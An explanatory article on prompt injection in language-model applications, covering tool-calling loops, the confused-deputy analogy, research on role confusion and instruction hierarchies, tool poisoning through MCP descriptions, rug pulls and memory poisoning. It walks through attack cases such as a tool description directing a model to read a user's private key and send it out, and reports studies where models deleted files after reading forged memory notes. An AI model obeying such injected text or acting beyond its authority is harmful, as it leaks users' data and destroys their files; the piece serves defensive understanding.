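# How Misread Context Becomes Exploitable Logic in Applications Built on Language Models

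## How an application turns a model's answer into an action

A large language model receives text and produces more text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. It can do nothing else on its own, so developers make products by surrounding it with ordinary software. This software gathers the text for the model and then uses the answer, for example by showing it on a web page, running it as a database query, or paying out a refund based on it. A person who controls even a small part of the gathered text can sometimes change the model's answer, and therefore what the software does. Security researchers call this prompt injection. OWASP, a non-profit foundation whose lists of common flaws guide many developers, ranked it first among the risks to such applications in its 2026 ranking, as SC Media reported in *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

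### A customer's question, step by step

Suppose a customer logs in to a shop's website and types "Where is my order?" to its assistant. The steps that follow are those that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the main suppliers of models, describe in their manuals for developers.

The shop's software first assembles the *context*, all the text the model receives for one answer. It includes the developer's instructions (be polite, talk only about orders) and the customer's message, and it may include a page of the delivery policy found by a search or notes from last week's chat. Each stretch of text has a *role*, a label such as system, user, assistant or tool that marks where it came from. The context also lists the functions the model may request, each with a name, a description in plain English and a schema that formally specifies the function's arguments. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's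 guide to this feature, explains that these definitions go into the system message, so the model receives even the list of available actions as text.

The model then processes the text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a likely next token from all the tokens before it, adds that token, and repeats. The process is the same whether the tokens form a sentence for the customer or a request to look something up. The shop's software separates the two only afterwards, when it parses the output.

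If the output is prose, the software sends it to the customer's browser. Some applications have the model write a query in SQL, the language of most databases, and pass that to the database. In the shop's case, the most likely output is a *tool call*: a structured request that names a function, such as `look_up_order`, and supplies an order number as its argument. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The shop's software extracts the arguments and runs the function, which queries the database. The model receives only the function's schema beforehand and the result afterwards, never the function's code. Security engineers use the word *sink* for a component at the end of such a path that interprets or executes whatever reaches it. The database engine, the browser and the shell (the program that runs typed operating-system commands) are all sinks.

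The database returns the order record, the software adds it to the context under the tool role, and the model runs again. This time the output will probably be the sentence the customer wanted. If it is another tool call, the software repeats these steps. Anthropic describes this as a loop that continues for as long as the model's output requests tools.

Each round adds text that the customer did not write and the shop may not have written either. An order record can include a courier's remark or a stranger's gift message, and the software may pass both to the model along with the delivery date. For some tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers, so the results of several searches can enter the context before the shop's software receives anything.

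### Where trust can fail

Trust can first fail when the model reads the context. The developer expects the model to follow the instructions and to treat the courier's remark only as information. Token prediction does not enforce this distinction, because of how models work and how companies train them.

The application can fail again when it handles the model's output. If the shop pastes the model's reply into its web page without neutralising any code the reply contains, the customer's browser will run that code. This flaw is known as cross-site scripting. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a Google paper by Santiago Díaz, Christoph Kern and Kara Olive that warns of it. OWASP's 2026 list also has separate entries for improper output handling and prompt injection.

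Either failure can occur without the other. A model can write a destructive query by mistake, without any attacker, and software that runs whatever it receives will run it. Conversely, careful software can prevent a misreading from causing harm. OpenAI recommends a strict mode in which every tool call reliably matches its schema. This ensures that the argument is an order number, but it may be another customer's. Other advice in the same guide is more useful against this error. If the application already has the order number, for instance from a menu the customer clicked, the developer should leave that argument out of the function and have ordinary code fill it in. OpenAI's example is a refund function with no arguments. The guide presents this as a way to reduce the model's work, but it also improves security, because a misled model can no longer choose whose order is refunded.

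### SQL injection and the parameterised query

Careless handling of text on its way into a sink is a much older problem than language models. In a *classic injection*, a conventional interpreter parses input meant as data as though it were code. SQL injection is the best-known kind, and OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* illustrates it with a program that looks up an account balance. The program holds the beginning of a query,

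`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name =`

and joins onto it whatever the visitor typed in the name field. Given an ordinary name, the database returns that person's balance. But the database receives one finished string, with no mark to show which characters came from the programmer and which from the visitor. A visitor who types fragments of SQL in place of a name therefore rewrites the query. The condition might now hold for every customer in the table, or a second command might follow the first.

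The standard cure is a *parameterised query*. The developer writes the whole of the SQL in advance, with a placeholder where the name belongs,

`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?`

and passes the name to the database separately. The database treats the placeholder's value as a value, whatever characters it contains. A visitor who types SQL into the field is now searching for a customer with a very strange name, and finds nobody.

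Parameterised queries have limits. A placeholder cannot stand for a table name or a sort order, so OWASP tells developers to check those inputs against a list of permitted values. A parameterised query also doesn't check whether the visitor is allowed to see the result. If a visitor replaces their own account name with a neighbour's, the query runs as written because the neighbour's name is valid data. If the program has permission to read both accounts and makes no check of its own, the visitor gets the neighbour's balance without injecting anything.

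### The confused deputy

Programmers met that kind of trouble on shared computers decades ago. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to the system's billing file, because it recorded how much computer time each customer used. *Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, explains that a customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to that file and let it overwrite the bills.

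The customer neither had nor needed permission to touch the billing file. A *confused deputy* is a program, like this compiler, that has more privilege than the attacker and ends up using that privilege on the attacker's behalf. The slides attribute the fault to a single program mixing the customer's authority with the administrator's and not keeping track of which one it was acting under.

The shop's assistant is in much the same position. It serves every customer, so its database account can probably read every order, but each customer is allowed to see only their own. If text in the context leads the model to output a call for another customer's order, and the software runs the call under the assistant's account, the database will allow it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C proposes that developers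 think of language models as "inherently confusable" deputies.

### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

In September 2022, Riley Goodside published a series of prompts that told OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an order of its own, and the model followed the order instead of translating it. The same thing happened when Goodside added a warning to the instructions that the text might contain tricks. A day after the first examples appeared, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) named the problem after SQL injection, because in both cases a program joins trusted and untrusted text into a single string. Willison hoped at the time for an equivalent of the parameterised query, but by April 2023 had come to think this would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, given how models were then built.

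Prompt injection now means an attack in which untrusted text in the context makes the model depart from what the developer or the user asked for. It is *direct* if the attacker types the text as a user, as when a customer tries to talk the shop's assistant into an undeserved refund. It is *indirect* if the text arrives in content the application fetches, such as a web page, an email or the gift message in the order record.

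Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake and colleagues instead planted text where an application was likely to retrieve it, and showed that this worked against real products, including the GPT-4 version of Microsoft's Bing Chat. When a user opened Bing Chat beside a web page in Microsoft's Edge browser, instructions on the page could steer the model even if the user couldn't see them. The attacker needs no account with the application and no contact with the victim, who may only have asked for a summary. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line of text in a CV so that the recruiter's screening tool will approve it.

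People often confuse prompt injection with *jailbreaking*, which is an attempt to get past a model's own safety rules, for example to obtain instructions for making a weapon. Sander Schulhoff (2024), in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, admits to having long treated jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection, until an online conversation changed that view. Willison (2025), in the collected posts *Prompt injection*, calls an attack prompt injection only if a program has joined trusted and untrusted text in the model's context. Someone who jailbreaks a model usually gets an embarrassing answer to their own question, whereas prompt injection targets an application and may harm its other users.

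Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap. Many chat products keep some of their safety rules in the developer's instructions, so a prompt injection that overrides those instructions can also jailbreak the product. But a filter trained to catch jailbreaks may well miss an injection. For example, an outsider's email might tell the model to find the latest sales figures and forward them to some address. This is an attack because it comes from an outsider, but the request contains nothing offensive or dangerous in itself, and an employee might send the same one every week.

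### Text on a screen, or a command

How much an injection matters depends on what the application does with the output. *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024), a report by the security firm JFrog on a flaw in a database tool, distinguishes *isolated* from *integrated* prompt injection. In an isolated injection, the model has no connection to any system that acts, so the damage stays within the generated text. In an integrated injection, the application links the model directly to executing commands or making decisions.

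One of the incidents in Willison's series shows how mild the isolated kind can be. In 2024 someone built a demonstration chatbot that answered questions from the manual of a program Willison had written. When asked about the meaning of life, it replied in the character of a witty gerbil. The manual didn't address the question, but the chatbot's search method ranks passages by similarity and always returns something. In this case it returned release notes containing a sample prompt that told a model to pretend to be a gerbil. There was no attack; the model mistook an example in a document for an instruction. The mistake was harmless because the output went only to a screen.

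The same mistake as in the gerbil example can do more harm when the model is able to search a mailbox and send messages, as in the personal assistant that Willison uses as a recurring example. An email might contain an instruction to send confidential figures to a stranger. If the model mistakes this for an instruction from the assistant's owner, the software sends the figures.

The line between JFrog's two terms, "isolated" and "integrated", is less clear than it looks. The recruiter's screening tool may only print a score, which sounds isolated, but if the score settles who gets an interview, the applicant's hidden line still affects that decision. JFrog's mention of decision-making would make this tool integrated. Prose on a web page also passes through a browser, which is a sink. It is therefore safer to trace where the output goes than to ask whether the application has tools. For applications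 that do have tools, David C suggests estimating the possible harm pessimistically, as whatever could happen if the attacker had direct access to them. By that measure, an assistant that can refund any order in the shop puts the shop's money at risk, while one that can only look up the logged-in customer's own orders exposes rather little.

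## Why a model obeys text that should only inform it

An application usually labels an outsider's text correctly. The shop's software puts the order record, including the gift message, under the tool role, and the stranger who wrote the message can't change that label. The model may still follow the message. To find out why, researchers have examined the internal numbers that models compute while processing such text, and have sent models conflicting instructions to see which ones they follow.

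### How roles rank the text in a context

In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed that models should follow an *instruction hierarchy*, which ranks the sources of text. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher source. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) ranks the system message first, then the user, then the earlier conversation, then tool results. In its formal version, each instruction in the context takes the rank of the message it came in, and the model should obey every instruction that doesn't conflict with a higher-ranked one. An action that goes beyond what a higher-ranked source authorised also counts as a conflict.

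Deciding what counts as an instruction is the hard part. Kariyappa and Suh give the example of an outsider who emails a company to ask when its next model will come out. An assistant asked to summarize new emails should only report the question, but one asked to reply to them has to act on it, and answering may conflict with a rule in the system message against sharing project details. So nobody can sort passages into instructions and data before knowing what the user wants.

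Nothing in the model enforces the ranking. The markers that open and close each role are tokens in the same sequence as everything else. Gupta and Tembey (2026) point out in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* that the same layers process all of it, with no hard boundary between instructions and data. A database's code guarantees that the value in a parameterised query is treated as a value, whereas how likely a model is to treat a tool result as information depends on its training.

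Role markers were first used to get language models to answer questions. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) recall in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that early models might follow a question with another question, so users typed "User:" and "Assistant:" in front of the lines to get answers. Developers later replaced these labels with special markers that software inserts, and over time came to rely on the markers to signal trust as well.

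Egor Zverev and colleagues devised the SEP score to measure how well a model keeps instructions and data apart. *ASIDE* (2025) uses the score and describes the procedure. The dataset has 9,160 pairs, each made up of an instruction and input data. The tester adds an unrelated instruction, sometimes to the instruction part and sometimes to the data part, and compares the outputs. A model scores well if it carries out the extra instruction when it is in the instruction part and ignores it when it is in the data part.

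Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a narrower test in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, changing only how much authority a statement's source had while keeping the task, the statement and its position fixed. Across 450 tasks, the trusted and untrusted versions led to different actions in 5.4% of cases where the statement competed with other evidence, and in 1.7% of cases where it supported that evidence. These small differences are ambiguous, because a model that ignored the statement in both versions would also show no difference. But Liao and colleagues found that untrusted evidence still influenced the actions.

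### Reading the role a model assigns

Ye and colleagues wanted to know which role a model internally gives to a piece of text, regardless of its label. For every token, each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers called a *hidden state*. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of those numbers. If the probe predicts the property correctly on new text, the hidden state contains that property in a fairly accessible form.

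To build a probe for roles, Ye and colleagues took passages of plain web text without instructions and wrapped each one in the markers of five roles in turn: system, user, the model's own reasoning, assistant, and tool. Because the words were identical under every label, the probe could only learn the effect of the label on the hidden states. A probe trained on ordinary conversations might have learned to detect the questions and requests that fill user text instead of the effect of the label.

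For each token the probe outputs a probability for every role. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the user role "Userness":

`Userness(t) = P(user | h_t)`

where `h_t` is the hidden state of token `t`. "Toolness" and the rest follow the same pattern.

They first tested the probe on a short conversation about growing tomatoes, using OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. The probe's training data had contained no dialogue. On average, it still assigned an 85% probability of being reasoning to the model's reasoning, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the assistant's replies. When they deleted all the role markers and ran the probe again, the figure for the reasoning was still 83%, even though the probe had been trained only on the effect of markers. The writing style had pushed the hidden states in the same direction as the label would have.

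The next experiment imitated an agent reading a web page. Using 200 real conversations and four open-weight models, Ye and colleagues moved user-written text from the user label to the tool label. Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, though it should have dropped to about zero if the label determined it. Toolness never went above 20%. On one of the models, relabelling lowered Userness only from 88.2% to 85.2%. Ye and colleagues call this *role confusion*.

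To test whether this confusion was related to an attack's success, the researchers wrote a single command to send a private file to an outside server and placed it inside 212 templates, which varied the formatting and what the surrounding text stated about the command's source. Each template went into a randomly chosen web page that an agent had to summarise. They then measured the average Userness of the command alone, without the template or the rest of the page, so that they always compared the same words. In 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest, with a nearly steady rise in between. Userness still predicted success after they controlled for the role that each template claimed. They also designed an attack that exploits a model's trust in its own reasoning, and found a similar relationship.

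The probes read the hidden states before the model produces any output, so the result does more than describe attacks after the fact. It is still a correlation across templates, and a phrase that makes a command look like the user's may also make the model more compliant for reasons unrelated to roles. The four models have 20 to 120 billion parameters, and it is unknown whether the finding holds for larger or closed models. Linear probes also assume that a role corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. Ye and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that labels, writing style and plain statements about the source all shift the probe's reading, and that the reading predicts behaviour.

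Gupta and Tembey, of the security company Operant AI, provide a partial check on two newer models. They adapted the probes to measure how much injected text resembled *system* text, and compared 2,000 attacks on each model with 1,000 harmless prompts. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On Qwen3.6-35B, the probes reached 0.82 for attacks that succeeded and 0.63 for attacks that failed. On Gemma-4-26B, the gap was much smaller, with 0.80 for successful attacks and 0.76 for failed ones. Both gaps are in the direction Ye and colleagues would predict, though Gupta and Tembey had rewritten some failed attacks until they worked.

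### Position, role and label pulled apart

Writing style is only one of the things that compete with a role label. A system message normally comes first, is sent in the system role and is worded like a policy, so any of these could be the reason when a model ignores it. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) separates these factors in WhoWins, a benchmark released in October 2026.

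WhoWins has 1,080 scenarios, each with up to five instructions that no reply can satisfy together. In one, instructions from five sources each specify a different way of capitalising field names. The instruction from the operator (the business running the application) specifies `camelCase`, while the one in a tool result specifies capitals joined by underscores. The model Qwen3-8B followed the tool result. Ordinary code can check which instruction a reply followed, so no second model has to judge. Laddha and colleagues kept the wording of each instruction fixed and changed only how it reached the model. They tested 14 open-weight models, most of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning ("thinking"), for a total of 26 configurations and 1,887,356 replies. Their percentages exclude replies that followed none of the competing instructions.

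Order mattered a great deal, but its effect depended on whether the two conflicting lines were in the same message. When they were, the first one won 72 to 95% of the time. When the same lines were in separate messages, the first won only 23 to 63% of the time, and the later one usually won in 16 of the 26 configurations. A test that puts both instructions in one prompt may therefore give the wrong idea of how an agent will behave, because tool results normally arrive as separate messages.

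The three model families differed sharply. The table's second column covers conflicts among user messages, tool results and saved notes. The third shows how often the models followed the operator's line when it came first, in the system message (for gpt-oss, the developer message).

| Family | Later line wins | Operator's line wins |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (0.6 to 14 billion parameters) | 69–89% | 6–17% |
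| Qwen 3.5 (0.8 to 122 billion) | 60–81% | 12–42% |
| gpt-oss (20 and 120 billion) | 51–58% | 63% and 76% |

Qwen 3 mostly follows whatever came last. The gpt-oss models mostly follow the developer, which is consistent with OpenAI training them to rank system messages above developer messages and developer messages above user messages. Training may not be the whole explanation, because the families also use different chat formats and Laddha and colleagues tested only two gpt-oss models. The gpt-oss models also sometimes took no action. With those replies included in the total, the larger model followed the operator's line 51% of the time and the smaller one 35%.

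*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split with a different design. The researchers gave models conflicting system and user instructions, such as a demand for JSON in one and plain prose in the other. For comparison, they put both demands in the user's message. Three of the eight models, including gpt-oss-20b, followed an instruction more often when it came from the system. Two showed no real difference. The other three (two Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B) followed it *less* often than when it came first in the user's message.

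In WhoWins, Laddha and colleagues sent the operator's policy first, either in the real system message or in a user message under a line of text naming it as the operator's policy. Surprisingly, in tasks where the model had to call a tool or write a file, the real system role did worse in all 26 configurations, by 6 to 49 percentage points. Layout may partly explain this. All three chat formats put the tool definitions in the system or developer message, so a policy there is next to a long list of functions, and the drop did not appear in tasks about output format, which have no such tools. On gpt-oss, the real system role helped in the other kinds of task, by 11 to 26 points.

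WhoWins supports Ye and colleagues' main point that a role label is one cue among several and often a weak one. Under the hierarchy, a user's text should always override a tool result. It did so in 77% of conflicts on gpt-oss-20b, 69% on gpt-oss-120b, and only 53% on Qwen3-14B without thinking. But WhoWins also suggests that Ye and colleagues go too far when they write that, to the model, "sounding like a role is indistinguishable from being one". When the operator's policy came last, gpt-oss followed it 88% of the time if it was in the real developer message, but only 54 to 63% of the time if it was labelled user text. Those models evidently respond to the role, even though the probes found plenty of confusion in them.

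The two studies are also hard to reconcile on the effect of position. Ye and colleagues found that text looks less like system text to their probes the further it is from the start of the context, and that adding real system markers makes no difference. This could explain why long system messages lose influence. Yet WhoWins found that on Qwen, a policy at the very start, where it should look most like system text, loses most of its conflicts. WhoWins did not examine the models' internals, so it can't show whether the policy looked like system text and lost anyway. Its instructions were also short, harmless and synthetic, so its percentages do not predict how often a real attack would succeed.

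Whichever instruction the model followed, it rarely mentioned the one it dropped. Laddha and colleagues searched for phrases that flag or hedge a conflict and found them in at most 2.92% of replies to two-way conflicts.

### Harmless text that misleads

The model that answered as a gerbil after reading Willison's software manual was following a sample prompt in the release notes, with no attacker involved. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this kind of mistake, called DistractionIF. Each test asks the model to do one job, such as translating or polishing a text, and the text contains three leftover fragments of everyday office work, such as an editor's comment or an interface label about the output format. A model passes only if it does the job, ignores all three fragments and keeps the format intact.

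Bigger models often did worse. Within the Qwen3 family, with thinking off, the pass rate fell from 66.0% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 37.6% for the 235-billion-parameter model. Su and colleagues also report that the gap between the probabilities models assign to correct and distracted answers narrows as size increases. Thinking worsened results in the smaller models of conventional design, up to about 32 billion parameters, but improved them in three Qwen3 models that use only part of their network for each token. Leading commercial models generally did better, though none was fully reliable.

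The small models may have succeeded partly because they couldn't follow the instructions they were supposed to ignore. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) tested models that generate answers from documents, with instruction-like passages planted in the text. When the planted instruction was to answer with one exact phrase, four Qwen3 and Gemma3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters complied at least 99.4% of the time. Qwen3-1.7B complied 62% of the time, mainly because it couldn't carry out the competing instruction. The same inability could explain some of the decline that Su and colleagues measured.

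Models also make the opposite mistake and treat the user's own words as material to work on. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah, 2026) tested 20 models on requests to edit a pasted text that was followed, on the next line, by a casual remark, such as a complaint about a bad night's sleep. The remark turned up inside the edited text in 7.7 to 66.7% of cases, depending on the model. One model edited a technical question to say that its author had had a "sleepless night". A blank line before the remark did not help any model significantly.

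Markers around the pasted text helped in 19 of the 20 models, lowering the rate from 19.0% to 2.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 32.0% to 11.7% for GPT-5.6-sol. Explicit boundaries are therefore worth having, even if they work only as a cue. The wording of the remark still mattered. In 17 models, the rate was significantly higher when the remark suited the pasted material, such as a code comment after code. This is consistent with Ye and colleagues' finding that models assign text to a source partly by how it reads, here in a setting with no attacker.

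### Misread source, or ignored rule?

Ye and colleagues conclude that the model misperceives the source of injected text: its hidden states attribute the text to the wrong source, and the model then treats it like a user's request. But a model might also register the source correctly, or at least register that something is wrong, and follow the text anyway. Separating sources more clearly would fix the first problem but might not help with the second.

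Some failures do look like the second problem. Kariyappa and Suh told Gemma-4-31B in the system message to answer only in English, and later had the user ask for French. The model kept to English in 61.7% of cases when one unrelated exchange came in between, and in none when there were eight. Yet when they asked the same model whether there was a conflict, it answered almost perfectly, even in the longer conversations, so it had the information but did not use it when writing the reply.

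Kariyappa and Suh also read the written reasoning behind the failures of three models on longer tests. Sometimes the reasoning left out the relevant instruction, sometimes it ranked the instructions wrongly, and sometimes it got both right but the answer still broke the rule. Most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures on safety tasks were of the last kind. In one example, the reasoning included the rule that the answer must not contain a secret code, but the answer contained it. Qwen3.6-35B more often ranked the instructions wrongly on the same tasks. In tests of simple formatting rules, its errors shifted from wrong rankings to missed instructions as the conversation grew longer. Written reasoning is an imperfect record of what a model computes, as Kariyappa and Suh acknowledge, but a single cause would be hard-pressed to explain such varied errors.

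Conflicts between instructions also leave traces in a model's hidden states. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) measured how much each of two conflicting instructions contributed to the first word of Llama-3.1-8B's answer. System and user instructions pushed in opposite directions in 25.6% of prompts, compared with 16.4% when an instruction backed by a supposed majority conflicted with one backed by a minority. But the system instruction contributed at least as much as the user's in only 6.5% of prompts, compared with 71.0% for the majority's instruction against the minority's. Balp-Straffon and colleagues predicted which side the same model would take with 97% balanced accuracy, using its hidden states just before it answered. Using only the type of conflict and the style of the prompt gave 80%. The system instruction usually lost, and being able to predict the outcome does not mean the model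 had worked out which side should win.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, make the fullest case that models obey injected instructions even when their hidden states signal an injection. They trained probes on eight open-weight models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injection. On kinds of attack, task and instruction absent from the probes' training data, the best probes reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98. The signal was also present when attackers had refined an injection until it worked. In 47.0% of the 634 turns where the probe for Qwen3-8B correctly detected an injection, the model recognised the risk in its reasoning but took no defensive action. In another 30.9%, its reasoning did not discuss the risk.

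Dong and colleagues call this a knowledge–action gap. To close it, they started the model's reasoning with a short reminder about injected instructions whenever the probe flagged an injection. On difficult tests, this cut the attack success rate for Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9%. So the hidden states contained useful information that the model did not act on by default.

It is less clear that the probe detects the *source* of the text. A probe can detect a suspicious order without any sign of who wrote it, just as a person might find a letter odd and still believe it came from the bank. For Qwen3-8B, the description that best matched the probe's signal was that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond, which comes close to recognising the source. For other models, the best match was the risk that injected instructions were influencing the planned response. The general statement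 that there was a risk of prompt injection was not the best match for any of the eight models.

In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed a model's hidden states as well as reading them. When the model was about to comply with an attack, they replaced its hidden state, one layer at a time, with the average from runs in which it had resisted. In Qwen3-4B, a probe could tell attacks from harmless messages with at least 80% accuracy at every layer, but swapping the state made little difference until layer 19 of 36. At layer 24, the swap turned compliance into resistance about 90% of the time. Four other models showed the same delay between detecting an attack and settling on a response. These attacks were mostly typed by a user, but the case most relevant to agents is instructions hidden in retrieved documents. For those, the swap worked no better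 in the main test than adding random noise of the same size, so that case remains open.

Gupta and Tembey's comparison shows that "the model detected it" can mean different things. PIShield, a probe trained to detect injections, was much better at identifying failed attacks than successful ones (0.90 against 0.64 on Qwen3.6-35B). Injections that are easy to recognise may also be easy to refuse. The role probes showed the opposite pattern, as Ye and colleagues' account would predict. But Dong and colleagues' exposure probe also did better on successful attacks (0.87) than on failed ones (0.81), so at least one warning signal is strong when attacks succeed.

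What models say about an attack is a poor guide to why they obey it. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) ran simulated trials in which an agent's saved memory contained a forged note claiming authority to delete files. The first version of the study reported that GPT-4.1-mini detected the forgery in 98.7% of trials and deleted the files in 99.3%. The detection figure was wrong because the keyword search had counted phrases such as "no indication that this is a fabricated authority claim", so it was not evidence that the model recognized the forgery and obeyed anyway. When Leong repeated the experiment, two independent model judges never both found a stated suspicion in any of GPT-4.1-mini's 150 replies.

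In a further run with ten models, all told to examine the note first, 509 replies deleted the files and only 25 of those also expressed doubt. This result isn't directly comparable with the 47.0% from Dong and colleagues. They read the private reasoning of one small model and counted every failure to take defensive action, whether or not the attack succeeded, while Leong counted completed deletions and read only what the models wrote in their replies. Still, models appear to rarely state a suspicion and then delete the files anyway. Some models seem not to check the note until told to. GPT-5.4 deleted the files in all 149 valid trials without an instruction to examine the note, and in none of the 150 trials with one.

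Leong also questions how much a probe can reveal about sources. In a balanced test on two models, probes distinguished text attributed to a user from text attributed to a retrieved document almost perfectly. But they were just as good at distinguishing two phrasings of the *same* attribution, and what they learned from one grammatical form did not carry over to another, so they could have been detecting only the wording. Ye and colleagues avoided this problem in training by using identical text under every label, but their later experiments varied the wording, so those results depend on it too.

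On this evidence, both happen, in proportions that differ by model and task. Role confusion better explains why the same command succeeds in one wrapping and fails in another, but it does little to explain why a model that can identify a conflict when asked then ignores it while answering. A more decisive experiment would change a model's internal representation of the source without changing the words, and test whether obedience changed. Leong tried something like this on seven models and changed none of 1,895 outputs, but counted only whether the tool's name appeared in the text, and on most of the models could not show that the method was able to change anything.

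Even a model that perceived labels perfectly could be misled, because a tool label identifies where a note came from, such as memory or an inbox, but not whether its claims are true. Leong found that all ten models would often delete files after reading a casual note, supposedly from a colleague, that gave a reason but claimed no authority. Six of them did so more often than for the forged official notice. The models could not tell from the text whether the colleague had really written the note.

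## How an attacker's text enters and alters the context

A model can't tell from text alone who wrote it, so an application's security depends heavily on who can write to the places it reads from. An attacker can type into the chat box, or leave text on a web page, in a record that a tool will return, in a tool's description or in the assistant's saved memory. Text typed into the chat box goes straight to the model, while text in saved memory may first pass through other people's software and wait for weeks.

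### From the chat box to the shop's own records

Anyone who can open the assistant can write in its chat box, and the model reads the message immediately, under the user role. On a public website, that may be anyone. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) tests such attacks on TicketOracle, a small concert-ticket application built for the purpose. The attacker has no password or internal network access, only the public chat box and a public way to post text about a concert.

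An attacker can write the text in a user's chat box, because most major assistants accept links that open a conversation with a prompt already filled in. Microsoft (2026) found businesses putting such links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. A reader who clicks gets a summary, but the prompt also tells the assistant to remember the business as a trusted source. The application has no reason to label the prompt as anything but user text. The attack is not clearly direct or indirect prompt injection, because the attacker writes the prompt and the victim submits it.

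The model reads a web page or document when the application fetches it, usually because the user asked a question that needs it. But Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that some attacks may work without any direct input from the user. The owner of a website can write anything on it, and people who post there can do the same within limits. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, sorted 12,075 injections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, by who had introduced them. Site operators accounted for 80.6%, outside parties whose content the site hosts, such as employers with job adverts, for 17.6%, and commenters and other users for 1.8%.

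Across their whole collection, about 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as comments, metadata and HTTP headers (technical lines that a server sends ahead of the page). Whether a model receives those parts depends on how the application prepares the page. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 summarising trials on 13 models, giving them each page in one of four forms. Smaller models followed up to 8% of the injections when the page arrived as plain text, but only 0.2 to 1.1% when it kept its structure. Converting a page to plain text removes clues that a passage was never part of the article.

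Tool results are easier to mistake for the company's own data. In one TicketOracle test, the attacker posts a concert review that contains an instruction to the assistant. Nothing happens until another customer asks what people thought of the concert. The application then fetches the reviews, and the model reads the planted one under the tool role, in a conversation the attacker has no part in. The gift message in the shop's order record works the same way.

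### Tool descriptions

Many applications get their tools from outside developers through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in late 2024 for offering tools and data to language models. The developer publishes or runs a *server*, which sends the application the tool descriptions that go into the context. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) traces several kinds of flaw to this design, in which the model reads the descriptions as trusted text before it writes the arguments of any call. A description can influence the model even if nobody uses the tool, whereas a tool result enters the context only after someone does.

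Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) named the resulting attack *tool poisoning*. The researchers wrote a tool that adds two numbers. In its description, they instructed the model to first read private files on the user's computer, including a key that gives access to other machines, and to copy their contents into an extra argument. They connected the tool to Cursor, a popular coding assistant. When the user asked for a sum, the model read the files and sent their contents to the tool's server.

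Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog showed a simplified view of the arguments, and the key did not appear even when the user expanded it. The model had received the full description, while the user saw only a summary, so the person meant to catch the attack had less information than the model that the attack had misled. Invariant Labs, which sells protection for such systems, published this as a demonstration and did not report a success rate. Cursor may well behave differently now.

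Invariant Labs recommended showing users the same description that the model receives. That alone would not protect against a *rug pull*, the company's term for a server changing a description after the user has approved it. To detect such changes, the company recommended *pinning*, in which the application stores a fingerprint of the approved description and checks the current description against it before each use.

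The public registry of MCP servers would give little help in spotting a rug pull. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers listed there in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, packages or network address between versions. In 40.6% the change was silent, meaning the wording or destination changed but the identifiers did not, and 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name. Applications that had already installed one of these servers received no notice of the move.

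Most of these changes may be routine maintenance, since even a reworded description counts as silent. Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious security finding, but the automated scanner behind those findings was right in only 56% of the cases Kraishan checked by hand. More importantly, none of the registry's 72,606 version records includes the definitions of a server's tools, so Kraishan could not count changes to the descriptions that models read. The census is better evidence that a rug pull could pass unnoticed than that rug pulls are common.

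### Saved memory and delayed effects

Many assistants save notes between conversations, such as a user's preferences, details of a project or standing instructions. The application adds these notes to later contexts, where the model treats them as coming from the user. An attacker who gets the model to save a piece of text can therefore influence later conversations too. The pre-filled links that Microsoft found were an attempt to do this. Microsoft calls the general attack *memory poisoning*, and says attackers can also carry it out by hiding text in documents or by tricking users into pasting prompts.

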